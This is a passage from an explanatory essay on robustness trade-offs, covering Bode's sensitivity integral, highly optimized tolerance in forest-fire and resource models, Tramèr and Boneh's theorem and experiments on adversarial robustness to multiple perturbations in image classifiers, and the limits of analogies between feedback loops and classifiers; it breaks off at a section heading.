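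*Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, 2018) reviews and extends this approach. For a linear system whose controller may be nonlinear, the integral of this ratio's logarithm is at least the total that Bode's theorem gives for the same unstable poles. The result assumes that the signals' statistics don't change over time. Its proof uses the mutual information between signals, so it applies even when the controller has no loop gain.

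For a nonlinear controller, Bode's equality becomes a lower bound, so the total can be higher than Bode's value but not lower. If it is higher, an engineer may be able to improve the controller at some frequencies without making it worse at others. The trade-off is unavoidable only for a controller that has reached the bound.

*Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) goes further by allowing the controlled system itself to be nonlinear. It also uses information theory, and its result reduces to Bode's formula when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the controller doesn't change over time. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang, 2022) extends the formula to linear systems with infinitely many unstable poles, provided that the sum of their real parts converges and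 L still falls fast enough at high frequencies.

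## What does highly optimized tolerance say is traded away?

Bode's integral counts every frequency equally, whether or not any disturbance occurs there, whereas highly optimized tolerance (HOT) considers which disturbances a system is expected to meet and how often. Jean Carlson and John Doyle introduced the theory in 1999. They argue that design or natural selection makes a system very robust to common disturbances but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. A power grid, for example, survives most faults, but a small one occasionally causes a huge blackout.

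### A forest planted for expected sparks

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a model forest on a 32 by 32 grid. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty, and one spark lands somewhere on the grid. Nothing burns if the spark hits an empty cell, but if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and any others it can reach by spreading between neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over where the spark might land.

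When trees are placed at random, adding more raises the yield only up to a critical density, where a connected cluster first stretches across the grid. Beyond that density, one spark can burn most of the trees, and the yield falls towards zero as the grid fills up.

A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can plant far more densely by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle simulated this with an algorithm that adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that most improves the expected yield. With sparks concentrated towards one corner, the yield exceeded 0.9. The algorithm left many firebreaks where sparks were common and few where they were rare. This kept the patches of trees small where sparks were common. Fire sizes then roughly followed a power law, so very large fires were rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

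Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived that the best patch area in a large two-dimensional forest of this kind is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local density of sparks.

Suppose sparks are 1,000 times as common in the western half of a forest as in the eastern half. The best patches are then 100 times as large in the east, say 10% of the forest each in the east and 0.1% in the west. Nearly every spark lands in the west, so the average fire burns 0.11% of the forest. If sparks start to fall evenly, half of them land in the east, and the average fire burns 5.05% of the forest, 46 times as much.

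With the same total length of firebreak, the forester could have made every patch about 0.33% of the forest, and the average fire would then burn that much wherever the sparks fell. That is three times what the optimized forest loses when sparks fall where expected, but a fifteenth of what it loses when they fall evenly across the forest.

Carlson and Doyle found the same sensitivity when they spread sparks evenly over an optimized forest. The chance of a fire rose in proportion to its size, because larger patches catch more sparks. On average, the pattern of sparks makes no difference to a random forest. Optimized forests are also sensitive to flaws. One tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through to the next patch, while one extra tree in a random forest hardly matters.

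The optimized forest is still safer than a forest with no firebreaks. A firebreak never makes a fire larger, so cutting firebreaks through a fully planted forest reduces the damage from every spark, though it uses land that could hold trees. Protection against sparks in one place trades off against protection in another only when the forester has a limited length of firebreak and has to take some from one place to protect the other.

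The optimized forest's fragility depends on how much the forester relies on the forecast. If sparks are expected to be equally likely everywhere, the best patches are all the same size, and no region is neglected. At the other extreme, a forester who is certain where the next spark will land can leave that one cell empty and plant all the others. Nothing burns if the forecast is right, but a spark in any other cell burns the whole forest.

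### One budget and two hazards

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, remove the geometry and keep only probabilities, losses and resources. Event i happens with probability p_i and causes a loss l_i, which shrinks as the designer spends more resources r_i on it. The designer minimizes the expected loss J within a total budget R:

$$J=\sum_i p_i\,l_i,\qquad l_i=f(r_i),\qquad \sum_i r_i\le R.$$

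For example, a town might have one unit of money to spend on flood and fire protection. Nine out of ten of its disasters are floods, and the loss from a flood or a fire is 1 divided by the money spent protecting against it.

A little extra money for one hazard reduces the expected loss at the rate p/r². At the best split, this rate has to be the same for both hazards, because otherwise the town could gain by moving money from one to the other. Each hazard should therefore get money in proportion to the square root of its probability. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the town spends 0.75 on floods and 0.25 on fires. Its expected loss is

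$$\frac{0.9}{0.75}+\frac{0.1}{0.25}=1.2+0.4=1.6,$$

while an equal split would lose 2.0. If the climate changes and the probabilities swap, the optimized town loses

$$\frac{0.1}{0.75}+\frac{0.9}{0.25}=0.13+3.6=3.73,$$

and the equal split still loses 2.0.

If the true share of floods is q, the optimized town loses 4 − 8q/3. This is less than the 2.0 it would lose by ignoring the forecast as long as floods make up more than 75% of disasters, so the forecast still helps if it is off by less than 15 percentage points.

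Doyle and Carlson's own loss function is slightly different. For this case it is 1/r − 1, so that spending a full unit on a hazard removes the loss entirely. This lowers each expected loss above by 1 but doesn't change the best split. Their general form is

$$f(r)=\frac{c}{\beta}\left(r^{-\beta}-1\right),\qquad r_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

where c sets the scale and β determines how steeply the loss rises as resources shrink. The town has β = 1. Doyle and Carlson argue that β should be 2 for forest fires, because firebreaks are lines that divide an area, and 1 for early websites, because links divided a long document into files.

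With these values, the model closely matched the sizes of 4,284 fires on land run by the United States Fish and Wildlife Service and of 130,000 web file transfers. The match is evidence about the size of losses, not about what happens when the forecast is wrong. It isn't strong evidence of optimization either. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody optimized these forests or websites as a whole, and that fires seem to have had a similar size distribution before people intervened. They suggest that natural barriers may stop fires much as firebreaks do. In their account of the forest model, Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential of HOT's main features.

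### Can a bigger budget remove the trade-off?

The town example does contain a conserved total. Because the loss from each disaster is 1 divided by the money spent protecting against it, the reciprocals of the two losses always add up to the budget. The optimized town loses 1.33 in a flood and 4 in a fire, and 1/1.33 + 1/4 = 1. A town that splits the money equally loses 2 in either, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

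This total is fixed only because the town has one unit to spend. If it had two units and divided them in the same proportions, its expected loss would halve, to 0.8 under the original forecast and 1.87 after the swap. Both are lower than the 2.0 that an equal split of one unit loses in either case. A larger budget can therefore reduce both kinds of fragility at once. More money cannot lower Bode's total for feedback systems that meet the theorem's conditions, because that total follows from the mathematics of feedback.

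HOT also needs a forecast. The town has to choose between flood and fire protection because its budget is limited, but it neglects fires because of the forecast. Bode's theorem contains no probabilities, so its total stays the same whether the forecast is good or bad.

Data compression, which is the case β = 0 in Doyle and Carlson's model, falls between the two. A compression program replaces each symbol in a file with a code word made of 0s and 1s. The loss is the length of the code word. To let a reader decode each word as soon as it ends, no word may be the beginning of another, and this is possible only if the lengths satisfy

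$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i}\le 1.$$

A symbol whose codeword has length l uses 2^−l of the resource, so shorter codewords use more. The total is mathematically limited, and once a code reaches this limit, shortening one codeword means lengthening another.

For a file with two symbols that appear 90% and 10% of the time, the best possible average is 0.47 bits per symbol, if we ignore that real code words have whole-number lengths. If the frequencies swap, the code optimized for the original frequencies averages 3.0 bits per symbol, while a code that gives both symbols the same length uses 1 bit in either case. The limit on code lengths forces a trade-off between the symbols, but the expected frequencies determine which symbol gets the longer code word.

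Whether HOT implies a conservation law thus depends on whether the limited resource can be increased. A town can raise more money, but a programmer can't get around the limit on code lengths. Anyone who uses HOT to argue that another system must be fragile has to identify the limited resource and explain why nobody can add to it.

### How firmly does Doyle claim that fragility is conserved?

Bode's 1945 integral predates HOT by more than 50 years, and neither the forest model nor the resource model uses it. Doyle and a medical researcher connected the two ideas in a 2002 article on biology and engineering. They define fragility at each frequency as the logarithm of |S| and analyse a simple feedback loop whose controller responds to past errors as well as the current one. The loop gain has the same form as the antenna's in the previous section, so total fragility across frequencies stays at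 zero however strong the feedback is. They conclude that "net fragility is, in this sense, a conserved quantity".

For feedback systems, they call this "arguably the most critical and rigorously established robustness tradeoff in complex systems". They write that the result holds for arbitrary control systems, and note that the total can be above zero in fairly rare cases, which makes the law an inequality. This is too broad, because the total can also be below zero, as it is for the loop gain k/(s + 1) in the previous section.

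They are more cautious about living things, writing that such trade-offs "presumably" constrain evolution too. Much of their support for the wider idea comes from examples such as Lego. Gluing the bricks together makes a toy sturdier but prevents them from being reused. Smooth bricks can be arranged in any way, but they make a toy that falls apart more easily than one made of ordinary bricks. This plausibly illustrates the middle claim, that a gain in one kind of robustness requires a loss in another. It can't support the strong claim, because nobody has defined a total that adds sturdiness to reusability, or shown that such a total stays fixed.

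Doyle's other papers also differ in how much they claim. *Complexity and robustness* (Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes intricate structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour as "inevitably intertwined". *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that systems become complex mainly to be robust, and that this complexity "can be" a source of new fragility. "Can be" is compatible with the weak claim, under which a careful designer could sometimes avoid the loss.

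### How much fragility can a cautious designer avoid?

A HOT design minimizes the average loss, so it allows a small chance of disaster in exchange for a slightly better average. Newman and colleagues object that most people wouldn't accept this trade. Their objection applies even if the forecast is right and the firebreaks have no gaps, because the optimized forest still has a few huge patches, and sooner or later a spark will land in one.

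They therefore changed what the forester maximizes. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the forester values the outcome at

$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With α = 1, this is the ordinary HOT forest, in which losing 50% is five times as bad as losing 10%. Lower values of α make the forester more cautious. With α = −3, losing 50% is about 19 times as bad as losing 10%, and losing 90% is about 2,700 times as bad.

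In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield was 0.904 for the HOT design, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5. Giving up less than 2% of the yield largely eliminated the biggest fires. Newman and colleagues call the cautious version COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

These results apply when sparks fall where the forester expects them. Newman and colleagues only conjecture that a COLD forest would also be more robust to unexpected sparks or a gap in a firebreak, because its largest patches are smaller. The town example supports the conjecture for a wrong forecast. If the town minimizes the expected square of its loss, which gives large losses extra weight, it should divide its money in proportion to the cube roots of the probabilities, or about 0.675 to 0.325. The table compares this split with three others.

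| Spent on floods / fires | Expected loss, forecast right | Expected loss, probabilities swapped | Loss in a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 (smallest average loss) | 1.60 | 3.73 | 4.00 |
| 0.675 / 0.325 (smallest average squared loss) | 1.64 | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.75 | 2.42 | 2.50 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the forecast is right, the cautious town's expected loss is 2.5% higher than the optimized town's. If the probabilities swap, its expected loss is 2.92, compared with 3.73 for the optimized town. That difference is almost half of the optimized town's disadvantage compared with an equal split.

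Expected loss barely changes near its minimum, so moving a small amount of money from floods to fires hardly raises it, but immediately reduces the loss if the forecast is wrong. Each further shift raises the expected loss by more and reduces the loss under a wrong forecast by less. Going from 0.60 on floods to an equal split raises the expected loss by 0.25 and lowers the loss after a swap by only 0.42.

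The trade-off remains even with caution, because every row of the table with better performance after a swap has worse performance under the forecast. The objection is to the idea that good performance requires extreme fragility. Newman and colleagues also warn that caution could reduce performance more in other models, including the resource model.

Carlson and Doyle had already accepted part of this. They noted that in the forest model a designer can protect against flaws or multiple sparks by giving up some yield, and that engineers commonly settle for less than the peak yield. Manning, Carlson and Doyle later agreed, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, that giving heavy weight to large losses can cut off the power law.

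Newman and colleagues found a mismatch between the forest model and real fires. In their version of the model, the number of fires larger than a given size falls as the size to the power −3/2, but in real data the power is about −1/2. Manning and colleagues explain that Newman's formula assumes closely spaced firebreaks. With few firebreaks, the resource model applies and gives −1/2. This defends HOT as an account of fire sizes, but it doesn't show that a forest has to be as fragile as the HOT design.

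Engineers can choose a cautious design to guard against rare disasters, but evolution works without foresight. Newman and colleagues suggest that natural selection might therefore produce HOT designs, by favouring whatever performs best on average. They add that cautious designs survive rare events better, so selection could favour them over a long enough time.

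## Can it be proved that robustness to one perturbation costs robustness to another?

In highly optimized tolerance, the trade-off comes from a limited resource, which for a classifier could be the evidence in a picture. If one perturbation can falsify part of that evidence and another can falsify the rest, a classifier that must withstand both has no reliable evidence left. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this kind of trade-off for a simple kind of data in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

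### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their model, each picture belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives d + 1 numbers, called features. One strong feature usually equals the class y. Each of the d weak features varies widely around a tiny average that has the same sign as the class:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

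Here α is a positive constant that sets how informative the weak features are together.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of ±0.03 and a variance of 1, and that the strong feature is always right. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, because its mean in class +1 is 300 and its standard deviation is 100.

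The adversary knows the class and has two kinds of attack. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each feature. With a limit of 2η, or 0.06 in the example, the adversary can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, but can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change across all features. A total of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, but spread over the weak features it would change their sum by only 2 out of 300.

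Tramèr and Boneh call two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier can beat guessing when its error is averaged over both. Their Theorem 1 states that these two attacks are mutually exclusive. For every classifier f,

$$\tfrac12\big[R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big]\ \ge\ \tfrac12,$$

where R is the error rate when the adversary makes the most damaging change within the limit. The table gives the accuracy of three possible classifiers in the example, in percent.

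| Rule | No attack | Small change to every feature | Large change to one feature | Average over both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the strong feature | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Add up the weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 50 |
| Use the strong feature unless the weak sum contradicts it by more than 300 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

### Why no classifier resists both attacks

Lowering every weak feature in a picture of class +1 by 0.06 leaves its strong feature at 1 and makes its weak features average −0.03. Reversing the strong feature in a picture of class −1 gives the same two values.

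The two attacks have produced pictures with exactly the same distribution, so any classifier must answer +1 equally often on both. Each time it answers +1, it is right if the picture began in class +1 and wrong if it began in class −1. If it answers +1 on a share a of these pictures, its accuracy is a on one group and 1 − a on the other. The same argument works with the classes swapped. For these two particular attacks, the accuracies therefore satisfy

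$$A_\infty+A_1=1.$$

An adversary who tailors the change to the classifier can only lower these accuracies, which gives the theorem.

For the two fixed attacks, the two error rates add up to 100%, so classifiers that are equally accurate on clean pictures have the same total fragility. This conservation law holds for every classifier, whereas the earlier identity for flipping shifts held only for linear ones. When the adversary adapts to the classifier, the two error rates add up to at least 100%.

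Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small rotations and shifts. Here the features form a grid, and moving the picture can put the strong feature in any of N places, hidden among weak ones. A classifier can ignore those places and rely on the weak features elsewhere, but then a small change to every feature defeats it. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction (N = 49) and at least 200 weak features, they describe one classifier with under 10% error against small changes and another with under 10% error against rotations and shifts. They estimate that any single classifier would average at least about 42.5% error over the two attacks.

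### What joint robustness cost in experiments

Tramèr and Boneh then tested whether real networks show the same trade-off by adapting adversarial training to several attacks at once. For each training picture, an algorithm builds one altered version per attack, and the network trains either on all of them or only on the one that causes the largest error. The table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The limits were 4/255 on the change to each pixel value and about 7.8 on the total change. The last column gives the percentage of pictures that the model labels correctly under both attacks, often called union accuracy.

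| Training | Clean | Per-pixel limit | Total limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Per-pixel attack only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total-change attack only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| All attacks | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Worst attack for each picture | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The best jointly trained model was 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the specialist under the per-pixel limit and 3.7 points less accurate under the total limit. Tramèr and Boneh report that training for joint robustness usually increased error by 5 to 10 percentage points across their experiments.

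Robustness to the two attacks is far from mutually exclusive here. The joint model's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 128%, while the theorem's upper limit for its simple data is 100%. Training only on total-change attacks also raised accuracy against the per-pixel attack by 53 points.

The loss was much larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Three models, each trained against one type of attack, were 91.1% accurate against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, 78.5% against those with a limit on the total change, and 71.8% against those with a limit on the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes). Without any trade-off, one model could have withstood all three attacks on 71.8% of the pictures, but the best model trained against all three did so on 52.4%.

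Part of this shortfall came from a failure of the training method. The models learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, which works well against small changes to every pixel but also made the training error flat around most pictures. The attack algorithm used in training follows the slope of the error to find harmful changes, so it found few. The models therefore seemed robust to the other attacks until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't need a slope.

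Two observations suggest that some of the loss on CIFAR-10 was also avoidable. First, the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures, so they had the capacity to fit both attacks and failed only on new pictures. Second, when Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on rotations together with per-pixel attacks, the best network averaged 73%, but a simple program could have averaged about 77%. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges, so the program could send pictures with these pixels to the rotation specialist and all others to the per-pixel specialist, matching both specialists' scores.

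Robustness to each attack separately doesn't guarantee robustness to a mixture. A CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 65.7% of images under both per-pixel changes and rotations when these were applied separately, but only 56.0% when weaker versions of the two were combined. Mixing per-pixel and total-change attacks lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Training against several attacks since 2019

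Later methods have reduced the trade-offs of joint robustness. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that a model trained against per-pixel attacks lost much of its original robustness after a single pass of further training on total-change attacks. To counter this, they trained the model to give similar outputs under both attacks on pictures it already classified correctly under one of them. This raised the share of pictures classified correctly under all three attacks to as much as 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

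In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that makes a network's weights less correlated and compared the result with earlier methods on the same CIFAR-10 network. The 2019 rows below are Tramèr and Boneh's method, the 2024 rows are Jiang and Singh's, and the 2026 rows add the new penalty to the 2024 method. The smaller limits are 2/255 per pixel and a distance of 0.5, and the larger ones are 8/255 per pixel and a distance of 1.5. The total-change limit is 12 in both cases.

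| Limits | Method | Clean | Per-pixel | Distance | Total | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2019 | 85.6 | 72.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Smaller | 2024 | 86.3 | 73.3 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Smaller | 2026 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Larger | 2019 | 74.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 50.3 | 35.6 |
| Larger | 2024 | 74.4 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| Larger | 2026 | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |

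The 2026 method scores higher than the 2019 one in every column at both sizes, including on clean pictures. Some of the gains are under one point and could be chance, but there is no sign that the method improved resistance to one attack by weakening resistance to another. The last column also nearly equals the lowest of the three individual scores, so almost every picture that withstands the hardest attack withstands the others too.

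*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports similar progress with a network that uses its several sub-networks differently depending on the picture. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 39.65% of pictures withstood all three attacks, compared with 35.84% for an older method. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 18.23% and 15.21%. Clean accuracy and robustness to each attack also improved on both datasets. These scores are low, and neither paper's comparison shows how close the joint models came to specialists of the same design.

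Models trained against only one attack remain much weaker against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. On average, a model's worst score across several attack types was 23.5 points below its score against per-pixel attacks. Models trained against per-pixel attacks were consistently weakest against total-change attacks. These results provide little evidence about whether a model trained against several attack types would have to give anything up.

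Robustness can also transfer between attacks in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training a CIFAR-10 model on each of 21 attacks changed its resistance to the others. Training on attacks with a pixel-based limit improved resistance to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to the pixel-based ones. The starting model was already robust to per-pixel attacks, so it had more of that robustness to lose.

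### Where the proof stops

Both attacks in the theorem reverse evidence, which is possible only because the adversary knows the class, but noise and fog don't depend on what the picture shows. Suppose one corruption sets the strong feature to zero and another sets all the weak features to zero. A classifier that adds up the features is still right 99.9% of the time without the strong feature and 100% of the time without the weak ones. The theorem therefore can't explain why models trained on noise lost accuracy on fog.

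The proof also requires the attacks to make pictures from opposite classes indistinguishable, even to a person. But people can still recognise CIFAR-10 pictures after changes of the size used in the experiments, so a better classifier might withstand both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real pictures. They hypothesise that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that resemble the features in the model.

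#### Limited influence

The size of the attacks also matters. Suppose the adversary in the example with 10,000 weak features can change each feature by only 0.045 instead of 0.06. To compensate, the limit on total change rises from 2 to 3, so the adversary can push the strong feature from 1 to −2.

No linear classifier can now label more than half of the pictures correctly under both attacks. A linear classifier multiplies the strong feature by a weight, so a larger change to that feature always does more damage. A nonlinear classifier can avoid this by using only the strong feature's sign, adding 225 to the weak sum when the feature is positive and subtracting 225 when it is negative.

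For a picture of class +1, the small changes lower the weak sum by 450, from an average of 300 to −150. The strong feature adds 225, so the average score is 75. If the adversary reverses the strong feature instead, the average score is 300 − 225, which is also 75. The score has a standard deviation of 100, so under each attack it stays positive for about 77% of such pictures. The classifier is right on the same pictures under both attacks.

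Tramèr and Boneh proved a version of this with slightly different numbers, in which such a classifier errs at most 35% of the time. They also showed that an adversary who splits the budget between the two attacks can still make every classifier do no better than guessing.

#### Three bands and a majority vote

Redundant evidence weakens the trade-off further. Suppose that a picture has three frequency bands, and that each band independently indicates the correct one of two classes 95% of the time. A classifier could take a majority vote. It is right when at least two bands are right, which has a probability of

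$$0.95^3+3\times0.95^2\times0.05=0.993.$$

If a perturbation forces one band to be wrong, the vote is still right whenever the other two bands are right, which happens with probability 0.95² = 0.903. It doesn't matter how far the perturbation pushes that band, because each band has only one vote.

The next table compares the vote with two other rules. The sum rule assumes that each band gives a normally distributed number whose sign indicates the class. Under that assumption, adding the three numbers is the most accurate rule for clean pictures. Total fragility is the sum of the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, under the three perturbations.

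| Rule | Clean | Band 1 forced wrong | Band 2 forced wrong | Band 3 forced wrong | Total fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 alone | 95.0 | 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Sum of the three bands | 99.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 299.3 |
| Majority vote | 99.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 27.1 |

Replacing the sum with a vote lowers clean accuracy by half a point and greatly reduces fragility in every band. For these data and perturbations, this refutes both the strong claim that total fragility is fixed and the middle claim that every gain requires a loss elsewhere. But whether the vote involves a trade-off depends on the baseline. Compared with a classifier that uses only band 1, the vote gains 90 points when band 1 is wrong but loses nearly five when band 2 or band 3 is wrong.

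The linear identity fails here because it requires each band to have either a finite flipping shift or no influence. When all three bands agree, as they do in an average picture, shifting a single band cannot change the vote. Each flipping shift is therefore infinite, and the total that equals 1 for a linear classifier is 0 here.

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem doesn't apply to three bands because their data contain only two sources of evidence, the strong feature and the group of weak ones. Each attack reverses one source and leaves a tie. With three bands, an attack on band 1 and an attack on band 2 both leave band 3 intact, so pictures from opposite classes remain distinguishable. An adversary who could reverse two bands at once would defeat the vote. An adversary limited to one band does more damage by choosing it after seeing the picture, because the vote is then right only if all three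 bands were right before the attack, which happens 85.7% of the time.

The bands have to be reliable, but their errors can be correlated. If each band is right 95% of the time, any two are both right at least 90% of the time, however their errors are related. If each is right only 70% of the time and they err independently, the vote is 78% accurate on clean pictures and 49% accurate when one band is wrong, slightly worse than guessing.

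It is unclear whether photographs contain enough reliable evidence in separate frequency bands. Yin and colleagues used filtering tests to find useful information at both ends of the spectrum, but ImageNet models restricted to coarse blobs or to very fine detail were much less accurate than ordinary ones. Fog isn't confined to one band, because it fades fine detail too.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

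A vote protects a classifier only if the classifier uses all the evidence, and ordinary training does little to encourage this. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how much a network can ignore. They built an ImageNet network that can run backwards, producing a picture from its internal numbers. They combined the 1,000 class scores from one picture with all the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

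They trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training. It rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label, but not for using all the relevant evidence in the picture. A network can therefore score well by relying on a few highly predictive features while ignoring redundant evidence.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than undefended ones to keep their answer when a change altered what the picture showed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed this into a general argument. A classifier is too sensitive if its label changes when the correct one doesn't, and too invariant if its label stays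 the same when the correct one changes. Fragility, as defined for corruptions, covers only the first kind of error.

The argument depends on how researchers measure the size of a change. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. Random noise can change the pixels by the same amount without changing what a person sees. If a researcher trains the classifier to keep its label under every change of that size, it will correctly ignore the noise but will also label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the researcher sets a lower limit, the classifier may still misclassify the noisy image. No single limit prevents both errors, because pixel distance doesn't match differences in meaning. A distance that did match would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

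They tested this on MNIST by making small changes that turned one digit into another. An algorithm made 100 such pictures by borrowing from similar digits of other classes, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the algorithm's pictures and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

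For 87% of test pictures, one of the models tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer under any change within this limit. On the algorithm's 100 pictures, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was valid, but it meant the model would ignore changes that people considered meaningful.

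As Tramèr and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in adversarial training from 0 to 0.4, the models became more robust in the usual sense, but their labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less often. Robust models may miss the faint edges of a low-contrast photograph for the same reason.

This trade-off comes from training the classifier to ignore changes that alter the correct label, so it isn't a conservation law either. If every change within the limit preserves the correct label, a perfect classifier makes neither kind of error. In practice, even models trained with a limit below 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than undefended ones.

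Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the models rely on features that are robust but have little to do with the digit's identity. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training should discourage such shortcuts, and the resulting models did agree with people more often. But when the perturbation limit was large, they still agreed with people less often than a model with no adversarial training.

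## Does anything like Bode's integral hold for an image classifier?

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem depends on attacks that reverse the evidence in a picture, so it doesn't cover fog or noise. A counterpart of Bode's theorem for classifiers would be a much stronger result, because Bode's theorem holds for any disturbance, but classifiers differ from feedback loops in several ways.

| Feature | Feedback loop | Image classifier | Does the difference break the analogy? |
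|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The output changes the input | The label never changes the picture | Not by itself |
| Order | The controller knows only the past | The network receives every pixel at once | Yes |
| Response | A wave grows or shrinks | A label changes or stays the same | Yes |
| Baseline | The same system without control | Another trained model | Yes |
| Linearity | Linear | Nonlinear | No, but the equality may become a lower bound |
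| Frequency | In time, without an upper limit | In space, up to a limit set by the pixels | Not by itself |

### Why order matters more than feedback

Bode's integral applies to feedback systems such as a cruise control, which changes the speed it measures. An image classifier has no feedback loop because its label doesn't change the picture, so there is no loop gain L and no sensitivity function 1/(1 + L) to integrate. The analogy may still hold, because some systems without feedback have similar limits.

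*Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) describes such limits for filtering, which means estimating a hidden quantity from measurements. Suppose an engineer wants to know the angle of a pendulum balanced upright on a cart but can measure only the cart's position. Any estimator will then have a sensitivity peak of at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100. The only good remedy is to measure the angle directly.

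Controllers and filters of this kind both work through time, using only what has already happened. A row of pixels shows why this matters. Suppose a program reads the row from left to right, predicts each pixel as 0.9 times the one before it, and keeps the prediction error. A wave of frequency ω, in radians per pixel, is then multiplied by |1 − 0.9e^{−jω}|. This factor is 0.1 for uniform brightness and 1.9 for the fastest wave. If the program can look at both neighbours, it can instead predict each pixel as 0.45 times their sum. The factor becomes 1 − 0.9 cos ω, which also runs from 0.1 to 1.9. But the average logarithms differ:

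$$\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\ln\left|1-0.9e^{-j\omega}\right|d\omega=0,\qquad \frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\ln(1-0.9\cos\omega)\,d\omega\approx-0.33.$$

The one-sided program obeys a waterbed law even though it has no feedback, but the two-sided program doesn't obey one, because it reduces waves more than it amplifies them.

Nonlinearity is a smaller obstacle. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Fang and Zhu, 2020) derives limits for every controller that uses only past and present measurements and keeps the system stable, including controllers based on deep learning. At each step, the controller's action depends only on earlier disturbances. The error is that action plus the new disturbance, so the controller can't cancel the part of the new disturbance that can't be predicted from earlier ones. If that part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the typical error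 is eventually at least σ, and more if the system is unstable without control.

This argument doesn't apply to a classifier, because it receives the picture and its perturbation together before producing an output. It would apply to a car that steers by camera, because the steering changes the camera's next image. But the argument would then limit how closely the car can hold its lane, not how often its classifier is wrong.

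### Amplified waves and changed labels

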